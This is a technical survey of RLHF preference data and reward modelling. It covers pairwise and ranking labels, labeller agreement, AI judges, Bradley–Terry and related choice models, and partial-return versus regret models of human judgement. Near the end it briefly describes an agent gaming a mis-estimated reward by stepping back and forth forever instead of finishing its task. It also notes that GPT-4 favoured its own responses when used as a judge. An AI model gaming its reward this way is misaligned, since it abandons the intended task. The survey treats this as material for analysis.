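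When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on all the pairs shuffled together as separate observations, it overfitted after one pass through the data. Each of a prompt's K responses appeared in K−1 pairs, so one pass trained the model on it up to eight times. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in a single training example, which also saved computation because the model had to process each response only once.

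Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the estimate from rankings split into pairs still converges to the true reward parameters if rewards are linear in known features and the standard ranking model holds. Its variance is larger than that of an estimate that uses the probability of the whole ranking. The dependence between pairs from the same ranking matters more for claims about sample size. With one ranking per prompt, InstructGPT's 33,000 training prompts for the reward model would give about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, but only 33,000 separate rankings.

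### Offline and online collection

Formally, offline and online collection differ only in the sampling policy. Offline, μ stays fixed. Online, the policy μ_t for round t depends on the data D_{t−1} from earlier rounds:

- Offline: (y_1, y_2) ∼ μ(·|x) for every record
- Online: (y_1, y_2) ∼ μ_t(·|x, D_{t−1}) in round t

In the version that *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses, μ_t is the latest policy, trained on the first t−1 observations. Online records are not independent, because an early label can change the policy and therefore the later comparisons. But the fitting formula stays the same because, given the earlier data, the probability of drawing a particular pair does not depend on the reward model's parameters φ.

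Data is "on-policy" when the responses come from the policy in training, which is not quite the same as "online". For example, the online algorithm in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) draws one response from the current policy and the other from π_ref. Lambert notes that practitioners also use "on-policy" loosely for data from any model in the same family. Most projects update μ in batches, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls only partially online. InstructGPT was close to fully offline, since most of its comparisons used responses from supervised models and some used responses from policies already trained with PPO.

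Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout training. In the robotics experiment, people made 700 comparisons between clips one to two seconds long. To estimate how much human error reduced performance, the researchers also trained agents on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. Human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. On one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels did better than synthetic ones because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The estimate of the effect of human error is rough because the human results come from a single run per task, while the synthetic results average five runs, and because one of the researchers supplied the feedback on two tasks.

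In the same experiments, the researchers tried to choose informative pairs. They trained three reward models, generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also found no benefit and went back to random selection.

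Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline collection, using 60,000 labels for each summarisation model. In the online version, labelling was fastest at the start, with three-quarters of the labels beyond the initial batch scheduled by the halfway point. They retrained the reward model 19 times. Their introduction gives the 71% preference for the online policy's Reddit summaries quoted earlier, but their detailed results table gives 64%, and 65% for news articles. These figures favour online collection, but the human evaluations were noisy. In the same table, the Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. The style tasks, where the two versions tied, needed only 5,000 labels.

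Online collection also made mistakes harder to catch, because a careless worker's labels might already have been used to train the reward model by the time the labelling company identified that worker. Labellers preferred the online model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, apparently in part because the model copied whole sentences, which labellers could take as a quick sign of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches as a compromise, which leaves time to check each batch before training on it.

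### How often labellers agree

In InstructGPT, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, whose labels were not used in training, agreed 77.3% of the time. On Ziegler and colleagues' four-way choices, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, which sounds worse, but random guessing would give 25% instead of the 50% expected for two options. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

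κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If we treat the InstructGPT judgements as two-way choices, 72.6% agreement gives a κ of 0.45. This is close to the κ of 0.47 for Ziegler and colleagues, who agreed with each other 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers much less often, at 38% for positive continuations (κ = 0.17) and 46% for Reddit summaries (κ = 0.28).

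The rate at which labellers agree does not show why they disagree. If two labellers each independently prefer y_1 with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1−p)², which is about 73% when p is 0.84. The rate would be the same whether everyone had the same preferences but chose noisily, or 84% of people always chose y_1 and 16% always chose y_2. Asking the same person the same question more than once can distinguish these cases. Self-agreement was 68% in the small test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which suggests that individuals' choices are substantially noisy.

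Published agreement figures also depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of images. Two annotators agreed 83.8% of the time when both chose an image, but κ was only 0.49 when ties were included as a third answer.

Filtering makes an even larger difference. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the raw labels had a κ of 0.489, on a version of κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Keeping only the three most similar labels for each pair, and removing pairs where even those were far apart, raised κ to 0.843. Removing the pairs with an average of 0 raised it to 0.878. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 after similar filtering. These values measure how consistent the remaining training data are. They are a poor guide to how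 often two people would agree on a new pair, and the filtering removes many of the cases where people really do want different things.

Even without filtering, combining votes hides disagreement, because a 3–0 vote and a 2–1 vote produce the same triple of prompt, winner and loser. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for publishing each person's label so that later researchers can distinguish a clear preference from a divided one.

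### Current datasets and AI-generated labels

Recent public datasets differ more in who labelled them than in the basic form of the record.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 169,352 | 115 people, one per prompt |
| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 | 1,500 people, one per prompt |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 | More than 6,400 people, three to five per pair |
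| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 | 3,603 people, at least ten on each of 2,582 prompts |
| *LegalRewardBench* (2026) | 1,331 | Automatic scoring with human checks |

HH-RLHF is an early dataset from Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment from their varied responses, and each of its comparisons is a choice among four candidates. HelpSteer3-Preference contains responses from 17 models, with two different models answering each prompt, so its μ is a mixture that may not resemble the reference policy of anyone who trains on it. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

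An AI label has the same format as a human one, but P(z | x, y_1, y_2) describes a model's choices. A reward model fitted to such labels learns the labelling model's preferences, including its mistakes. The 2023 datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar used GPT-4 as the labeller. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored only 86.0% on RewardBench, well behind the best reward models trained on human labels, and tended to favour its own responses. Newer AI judges are stronger, but researchers still take precautions against bias. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), whose judges included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie.

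In LegalRewardBench, people agreed with the automatic labels about 80% of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with each other. That check covered 5% of the data, or about 67 pairs, so either figure could be off by nearly ten percentage points.

Some labels need no judge because the way the responses were made determines the winner. Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to imitate an expert player, then paired clips of the agent with clips of the expert and automatically marked the expert's as better. Lambert describes a similar method for language models. A developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then asks for one without that rule. The developer stores the first poem as the winner and the second as the loser, with the prompt that includes the rule. These labels are cheap and consistent, but they reflect only the rule, and the losing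 poem may well be better.

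## The assumed link between reward and choice

Preference data consist of choices, while a reward model outputs numbers. To connect the two, developers assume a choice model, which gives the probability that a person picks one response over another, given their rewards. Nearly all RLHF work uses the Bradley–Terry model from line 3 of the chain:

P(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = σ( r*(x, y_1) − r*(x, y_2) )

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other; in RLHF, responses take the place of players.

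The formula has two classic derivations. One starts from an assumption about noise in people's judgements, and the other from an assumption about the choices themselves.

### Deriving the formula from noisy judgements

Write r_i for r*(x, y_i). Suppose that a person who reads response i perceives its reward plus some random noise, r_i + ε_i, and picks the response with the higher total. This is a random utility model. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the noise terms are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution:

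P(ε_i ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t))

The Gumbel distribution is a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a short proof, which amounts to working out which of two alarms goes off first.

1. Write ε_i = −log Y_i. Then Y_i has an exponential distribution, P(Y_i > t) = e^(−t).
2. The person picks y_1 when r_1 − log Y_1 > r_2 − log Y_2, which is the same as Y_1/e^(r_1) < Y_2/e^(r_2).
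3. Let v_i = e^(r_i). The quantity Y_i/v_i behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that rings at a random moment, at an average rate of v_i. The person picks the response whose alarm rings first.
4. To find the probability that the first alarm wins, add up the chances that it rings at time t while the second is still silent: ∫ v_1 e^(−v_1 t) e^(−v_2 t) dt = v_1/(v_1 + v_2), with t running from 0 to infinity.
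5. Dividing the top and bottom by v_1 gives 1/(1 + e^(−(r_1 − r_2))) = σ(r_1 − r_2).

In the running example, the rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for explanations A, B and C give rates of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. People therefore choose A over B with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) = 73.1%, A over C with probability 88.1%, and B over C with probability 73.1%.

The noise can come from one person judging differently on different occasions. But *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the same formula for annotators whose judgments never change. Each annotator adds a fixed personal bias to the reward of each response, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. A good fit to the formula therefore doesn't show which kind of noise is present.

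### Deriving it from Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a choice axiom, stated without reference to noise, under which the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever other options are available. If people pick A 2.72 times as often as B when those are the only options, they will still do so when C is also available.

To derive a formula from this, let v_i be the probability of choosing option i from the full set. In any smaller set S, the axiom keeps the ratios at v_i/v_j, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so

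P(i | S) = v_i / Σ_{j∈S} v_j

With two options and r_i = log v_i, this is the Bradley–Terry model. For pairs, the axiom implies that odds multiply, which researchers can test. If the odds of A over B and of B over C are both e ≈ 2.72, the odds of A over C must be e² ≈ 7.39, a probability of 88.1%.

Holman and Marley showed that independent Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom for sets of any size. Yellott proved that no other independent, identically distributed noise does so when people choose among three options as well as two. With pairs alone, some other distributions fit equally well, though he considered them unappealing. The pairwise data common in RLHF could therefore support the logistic formula but could not establish that the underlying noise is Gumbel.

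### Normal noise

Thurstone had proposed a random utility model in 1927, with normally distributed noise. If s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, his model gives

P(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = Φ( (r_1 − r_2) / s )

Setting s to 1.62 makes the two models agree at a reward gap of 1. They then stay close over the range where most difficult comparisons fall:

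| Reward gap | Gumbel noise (Bradley–Terry) | Normal noise (Thurstone) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The models differ more on rare mistakes. At a gap of 5, people choose the worse response about once in 150 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and once in 1,000 under Thurstone, so a single surprising label is much stronger evidence against a large gap in Thurstone's model. The main advantage of the logistic version is convenience. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the function and its gradient, which training uses, both have simple closed forms. They also describe a general family of models that replace the logistic function with any increasing "link function" F that satisfies F(z) = 1 − F(−z). In one of these models, the probability of choosing the better response rises linearly with the gap and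 reaches 1 at a gap of 1.

### From pairs to rankings

The race between alarms also gives a model of rankings. Start one alarm for each of K responses, and rank the responses in the order in which their alarms ring. Exponential waiting times have no memory, so after the first alarm rings, the others are in effect starting a new race. If r_(k) is the reward of the response in position k, the probability of a complete ranking is

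P(y_(1) ≻ y_(2) ≻ … ≻ y_(K) | x) = ∏_{k=1}^{K−1} [ e^(r_(k)) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} e^(r_(j)) ]

This is the Plackett–Luce model. With two responses, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. When only the best of several responses is recorded, the first factor alone gives the probability of that choice.

In the example, A comes first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 66.5%, and B then beats C with probability 73.1%, so the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C has a probability of 48.6%, and the reverse ranking 2.4%. Three separate comparisons would all agree with A ≻ B ≻ C 47.1% of the time. The probabilities differ because a ranking uses one draw of noise for each response, while separate comparisons use new draws each time.

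### Why noisy choices contain more information

Suppose people always chose the response with the higher reward, and so preferred A to B, B to C and A to C every time. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would explain these choices, but so would 100, 1 and 0, and no amount of data could distinguish the two sets. The difference matters when training a policy. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time earns an average of 1 under the first set, the same as always writing B, but 50 under the second.

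When choices are noisy, their frequencies reveal the size of the gap. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the rewards gives

r_1 − r_2 = log [ P / (1 − P) ]

If 731 of 1,000 people choose A over B, the estimated reward gap between A and B is log(731/269) = 1.00. If 881 of 1,000 choose A over C, the estimated gap between A and C is 2.00. Perfectly reliable labellers would choose A every time in both comparisons, which would show that A is better but not by how much. This is why, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, a noisy labeller can sometimes provide more information than a perfectly reliable one.

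Large gaps are hard to measure this way. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.23 when the true gap is 1 and about 1.2 when it is 5. With a gap of 5, all 100 labels also have about a 50% chance of favouring the same response, in which case the data put no upper limit on the gap. Sun and colleagues find the same problem in their error bound for neural reward models and recommend comparing responses whose rewards are fairly close.

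The estimated sizes of reward gaps also depend on the assumed noise. If 99% of people prefer one response, the gap is 4.6 under Bradley–Terry but 3.8 under the matched Thurstone model.

Developers rarely observe such choice frequencies directly. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by users' votes. Its users had compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, so each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In a typical RLHF dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. The reward model has to estimate frequencies by treating similar responses alike, so the estimated reward gaps depend on which responses it treats as similar.

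### How precise people are

Some labellers choose the better response more reliably than others. To allow for this, researchers add a precision parameter, often called the rationality coefficient. Most papers write it as β, but β is already the KL coefficient here, so call it α:

P(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = σ( α [r*(x, y_1) − r*(x, y_2)] )

When α = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either response. As α grows, the probability that they pick the response with the higher reward approaches 1. In the random utility model, α is 1 divided by the scale of the Gumbel noise.

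*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies this formula in a third way. It assumes a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by a given amount on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the formula above is the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no further assumptions. A smaller shortfall means a larger α. When people choose between A and B, the average shortfall is 0.27 for α = 1 and 0.12 for α = 2.

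Comparisons alone can't separate α from the scale of the reward. Multiply every reward by a positive number c and divide α by c, and nothing changes:

(α/c) (c r_1 − c r_2) = α (r_1 − r_2)

Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with α = 1 therefore predict the same choice probabilities as rewards of 20, 10 and 0 with α = 0.1. Researchers usually fix the scale by setting α = 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) does the equivalent by setting the noise scale to 1. People are then predicted to choose the better of two responses 73.1% of the time when their rewards differ by one unit.

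Developers can still compare the precision of labellers who share the same rewards. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) does this by having the labellers judge the same pair. If one labeller chooses A over B 73.1% of the time and another 88.1% of the time, their log odds are 1 and 2, so the second is twice as precise. Finding either labeller's absolute precision requires a pair with a known reward gap. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that most tasks have no such pair.

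Estimating the precision α can help even when people's mistakes aren't random. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a model with a learned α can approximate many known systematic biases, and that this improves the inferred reward. But with any positive α, the model predicts that people will prefer the better response more than half the time, so it can't explain a case where three-quarters of them prefer the worse one.

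An example of such a bias is the Linda problem, a psychology experiment about a woman who was a student activist. Most people judge it more likely that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, trained models on questions of this kind, with labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. They gave each comparison its own precision:

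α = σ( k(θ − D) )

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and k and θ are settings. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with D = 0.9 gets a precision of 0.02 and has almost no effect on training, while one with D = 0.1 gets 0.98. The resulting models chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way. The improvement depended on information from outside the comparisons, because the language model had to identify which labels to ignore. The biased labels were also artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would detect real labellers' biases.

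### Careless answers and ties

Precision can't account for someone who occasionally clicks the wrong button. Under Bradley–Terry, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap grows, whatever the value of α above zero. Christiano and colleagues argued that people have some constant chance of making an error even on obvious comparisons. They assumed that a labeller follows the formula 90% of the time and answers at random the other 10%. Half of the random answers favour each option, so, with Δ for the reward gap r_1 − r_2,

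P(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = 0.9 σ(Δ) + 0.05

This probability stays between 5% and 95%. In the example, the probability of choosing A over B falls from 73.1% to 70.8%, and the probability of choosing A over C falls from 88.1% to 84.3%.

The correction matters most for isolated mistakes. If the true gap is 10 and a labeller picks the worse response, the standard model gives that choice a probability of about 0.00005, which adds −10 to the log-likelihood. Fitting would shrink the estimated gap to avoid that penalty. With the correction, the same label has a probability of 0.05 and adds only −3. However, the corrected model can't fit a pair on which people agree 99% of the time. Christiano and colleagues chose the 10% in advance instead of estimating it for each labeller or task.

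Bradley–Terry has no place for ties either. Christiano and colleagues' half-and-half labels pull the fitted rewards together but give no probability of a tie. The Rao–Kupper model of 1967 does give one. In effect, it assumes that people declare a winner only if the difference they perceive is larger than some threshold t:

- P(y_1 wins) = σ(Δ − t)
- P(y_2 wins) = σ(−Δ − t)
- P(tie) = 1 − σ(Δ − t) − σ(−Δ − t)

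With t = 0.5, A beats B 62.2% of the time, B beats A 18.2% of the time, and they tie 19.5% of the time. Two equally good responses would tie 24.5% of the time.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares the Rao–Kupper model with the Davidson model of 1970, which keeps the ratio of wins to losses that Luce's axiom requires. Many developers discard ties, and the effect depends on which model is right. If Davidson's is right, the remaining comparisons follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and discarding ties only shrinks the dataset. If Rao–Kupper is right, the remaining comparisons exaggerate the gaps. In the example, A would win 3.41 times as often as B, so a standard fit would give a gap of 1.23 instead of 1. There is little evidence on which model is more accurate for RLHF. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling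 ties, but its experiments had no human-labelled data containing them.

### What the model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model and its extension to rankings rest on five assumptions, each of which could fail in the example about tides.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| One number describes the quality of each response | A is clearer and B more detailed, and the weight people give to each changes with the comparison |
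| Only the difference between the two rewards matters | People tend to choose whichever response they read second |
| Other options make no difference | Seeing C makes people more favourable to A than to B |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | B and C are nearly identical, so small differences between them are easy to see |
| All choosers have the same rewards and the same kind of noise | Parents prefer A and physicists prefer B |

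Luce's axiom assumes independence from other options, and a standard objection to it is the "red bus–blue bus" problem. Suppose people choose among A, B and an exact copy of A. They would probably still choose B about 27% of the time and split the rest between the two copies. The model instead gives the copies a combined 84.5% and B only 15.5%. But if every option had the same number of copies, the model would leave the proportions unchanged. Yellott illustrates this with drinks. Offering several identical cups of coffee, along with equal numbers of identical cups of tea and glasses of milk, shouldn't change how often people choose coffee. The axiom is therefore more plausible when the options are about equally distinct. The problem affects rankings and choices among several responses more directly than it affects isolated pairwise comparisons.

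Under strong stochastic transitivity, if people choose response A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Fang and colleagues note that this condition holds for a broad class of models based on reward differences, including Thurstone's, so changing the noise distribution doesn't remove it.

This assumption can fail even when everyone agrees on the order. Suppose that C is a copy of B with one spelling mistake, and that 95% of people choose B over C. If 55% choose A over B because they like its style, the model requires at least 95% to choose A over C. A figure just above 55% seems more likely, because one spelling mistake matters little when two explanations differ in every other way. The assumption is also known to fail when preferences are circular or when people within a population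 want different things.

These assumptions reduce how much the model has to estimate. Nine responses have 36 pairwise probabilities, but Bradley–Terry describes them with eight independent reward differences. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, is sceptical that a single number can represent preferences, noting that they change during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and combine many qualities.

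### How much depends on the exact formula

The exact shape of the noise matters less if the reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Sun and colleagues call this order consistency. Whenever one response has a higher true reward than another, it also has a higher fitted reward, though the size of the difference may be wrong. Order consistency is enough for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward.

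A weaker assumption than the logistic function is that a labeller picks the better response with probability ξ(|Δ|), where Δ is the difference in reward between the two responses and ξ is any increasing function with values between ½ and 1. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are special cases. The order of the responses is still recoverable in principle, because if the better response in each pair wins more than half the time, the most accurate possible predictor, given unlimited labels for every pair, always favours it.

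Their formal guarantee covers imperfect models, but only under strict conditions. Let ε be less than 3/20 and δ be between 0 and 1. Suppose the model's ordering matches the labels at least 1 − δε of the time. Suppose also that, on all but a fraction q of pairs, the labels are correct with probability at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε. Then the model matches the true order at least 1 − 4ε − q − δ of the time.

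With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the model has to match 99.95% of the labels, and nearly all labels have to be at least 99.5% reliable. The theorem then guarantees that at least 91% minus q of the ordering is correct. Even the loosest permitted values require the model to match more than 85% of the labels. If the disagreements between InstructGPT's labellers were all independent noise, even a perfect model could match at most about 84% of their labels. The theorem therefore doesn't cover data like theirs, although the simpler argument about unlimited labels does.

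Sun and colleagues also tested an alternative to Bradley–Terry. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether each response had won its comparison, without showing it the other response, and used the classifier's log odds as the reward. In the running example, if each opponent is equally likely, A wins 80.6% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 19.4%. The resulting rewards of 1.42, 0 and −1.42 are in the right order but further apart than the Bradley–Terry rewards.

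They ran more than 12,000 experiments with six base language models and two datasets, one on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness. Existing reward models replaced human annotators and provided the "true" rewards. They judged each method by how much it improved the true reward when choosing the best of 500 responses. With 40,000 comparisons, they varied the annotators' precision so that between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% were wrong, while the classifier was more robust as errors increased. When α was 1, the classifier did better than Bradley–Terry at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

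This is good evidence that a reward model can select good responses without using the Bradley–Terry formula. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the formula is wrong, because the simulated annotators followed the logistic function exactly. Bradley–Terry often performed worse even though it was the correct model of their choices.

In a further experiment, the annotators compared responses to different prompts. This improved the results, especially when responses to the same prompt were of similar quality, because larger gaps in quality lead to fewer wrong labels. A reward model can easily score answers to two unrelated questions on one scale, but it is much less clear that people could do so reliably.

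Order consistency is also not enough for the usual policy objective, which weighs the expected reward against a KL penalty. Changing the rewards in the example from 2, 1 and 0 to 8, 1 and 0 preserves their order, so best-of-500 sampling would select the same responses. But a policy trained with the same β would move much further from the reference policy to produce A, because the larger reward can outweigh a larger penalty.

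## What the human is assumed to be judging

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability, but it doesn't specify what the scores measure. When a person compares two complete explanations of the tides, the natural score is the reward of each response. Choosing a score is harder for clips of a moving robot, because each clip contains many small rewards and usually stops before the robot has finished the task. A developer has to make assumptions about how people combine what they saw, whether they allow for what happens next and, if some of the action was out of view, how they infer what they missed.

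### Adding up the rewards

The standard assumption is that people add up the rewards in each segment. Let τ be a segment of k steps. Its partial return is

R(τ) = r(s_0, a_0) + r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_{k−1}, a_{k−1})

and the choice model becomes

P(τ_1 ≻ τ_2) = σ( R(τ_1) − R(τ_2) )

Christiano and colleagues used this formula without discounting, which they say could be read as assuming that people don't care when things happen within a clip. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adds up per-step rewards in the same way, over clips of an agent moving among obstacles.

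For example, an agent on a grid might lose 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another, two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the formula predicts people will choose each one half the time. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a similar example and suspect their readers will tend to pick the segment that approaches the goal.

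Partial return can even favour the worse behaviour. In another of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash, so the car has lost no points. A second car avoids a crash but gets scraped, which loses it some points. If only the points inside the clip count, the first car scores higher.

### Judging by regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the highest expected future reward from state s, this time without a KL penalty. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The difference A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The regret of a segment is its total shortfall:

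regret(τ) = Σ_t [ V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) ] = −Σ_t A*(s_t, a_t)

P(τ_1 ≻ τ_2) = σ( regret(τ_2) − regret(τ_1) )

When every action has a predictable result, Q*(s_t, a_t) is the immediate reward plus V*(s_{t+1}). The intermediate values then cancel:

regret(τ) = V*(s_0) − [ R(τ) + V*(s_k) ]

Regret therefore depends on both the partial return and where the segment began and ended. On the grid, V* is minus the number of steps to the goal. The segment that approaches the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the other has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The predicted share of people who choose the first segment rises from 50% under partial return to σ(4) ≈ 98% under regret.

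Chance complicates this, because a good decision can turn out badly. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, distinguish regret from the change in expected return, R(τ) + V*(s_k) − V*(s_0), which scores what actually happened. In the earlier conversation about tides, explaining at once earned 1, while asking a question first earned 2 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. If people compare only the first turn, the three scores are:

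| First turn | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain at once | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Ask, and the child answers | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Ask, and the child loses interest | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |

Partial return favours explaining at once. Regret favours the question even if the child loses interest, because asking had the higher expected return. The change in expected return favours the question only when the child answers. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training and interface design influence which one they judge.

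### How well each model predicts real choices

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the game. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick, and some squares held coins or roadblocks. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk played practice rounds and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Of 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did poorly on a test of the rules and 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The other 50 supplied 1,812 preferences.

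The researchers had set the rewards, so they could calculate each segment's partial return and regret and only had to fit the scale. They measured each model's average loss on held-out data, where the loss is −log of the probability the model assigned to the recorded choice. The last column converts this average into a typical probability, e^(−loss).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the recorded choice |
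|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 53.8% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56.4% |
| Separate weights for start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 57.8% |

Regret predicted choices modestly better than partial return, and the more flexible model in the last row predicted them better than both. With the weight on partial return set to 1, that model's weights were 0.94 on the end value and −0.53 on the start value. The regret model fixes these weights at 1 and −1, and the partial return model fixes both at 0. People apparently cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the money it made on the way, but made only about half of regret's correction for where it had started. Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not improve any of the models.

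The difference mattered more for learning a reward function. With about 180 or more of the preferences, both models led to near-optimal driving, but with about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The preferences included a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected specifically to improve the partial return model's results. Without that batch, the partial return model did worse than driving at random.

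These participants knew the rewards and could see the whole map, which raters of robots or chatbots usually can't. The van's moves were also deterministic, so the experiment couldn't separate regret from the change in expected return. Regret also takes a lot of computation to use, because V* depends on the reward function and has to be estimated again whenever the fitted reward changes.

The regret model also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. *SP3O* (2026) makes the weaker assumption that they understand how the situation would develop under the policy they are judging. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses the "bootstrapped return" R(τ) + V(s_k), where V is the future reward the person anticipates. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts the same model.

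Developers can also try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed some participants the calculated regret or partial return of each segment and trained others to judge by one of the two. Both methods brought choices close to the intended preference model. However, showing people these values requires already knowing the reward function, and in a follow-up the trained participants did not apply their training to a new game, possibly because of fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question is much easier, but it had significant effects only for some preference models in some settings.

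### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Under both partial return and regret, people add up some function g(s, a) over each segment and compare the totals. The function is the reward under partial return and the optimal advantage, A*, under regret, but the fitting procedure is identical. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer who assumes partial return when people judge by regret will therefore recover an estimate of A* and treat it as the reward.

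If the estimate is exact, this does little harm. On the grid, a step towards the goal now earns 0 instead of −1, and a step away earns −2. The best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so no policy can total more than 0. The policies that reach 0 are exactly those that were optimal under the original reward. Each reward also shows immediately whether a step was good. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, agents learned faster from these rewards than from the true reward.

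The trouble comes from errors in the estimate. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal a constant error, because adding the same number to every step leaves them unchanged. If the fitted function is too high by 1.1, a step towards the goal earns 1.1 and a step away earns −0.9. The agent can then collect unlimited reward by stepping back and forth, gaining 0.2 per round trip, and never reaching the goal. If every loop loses reward instead, the agent will hurry to end the task, even when it would do better to continue.

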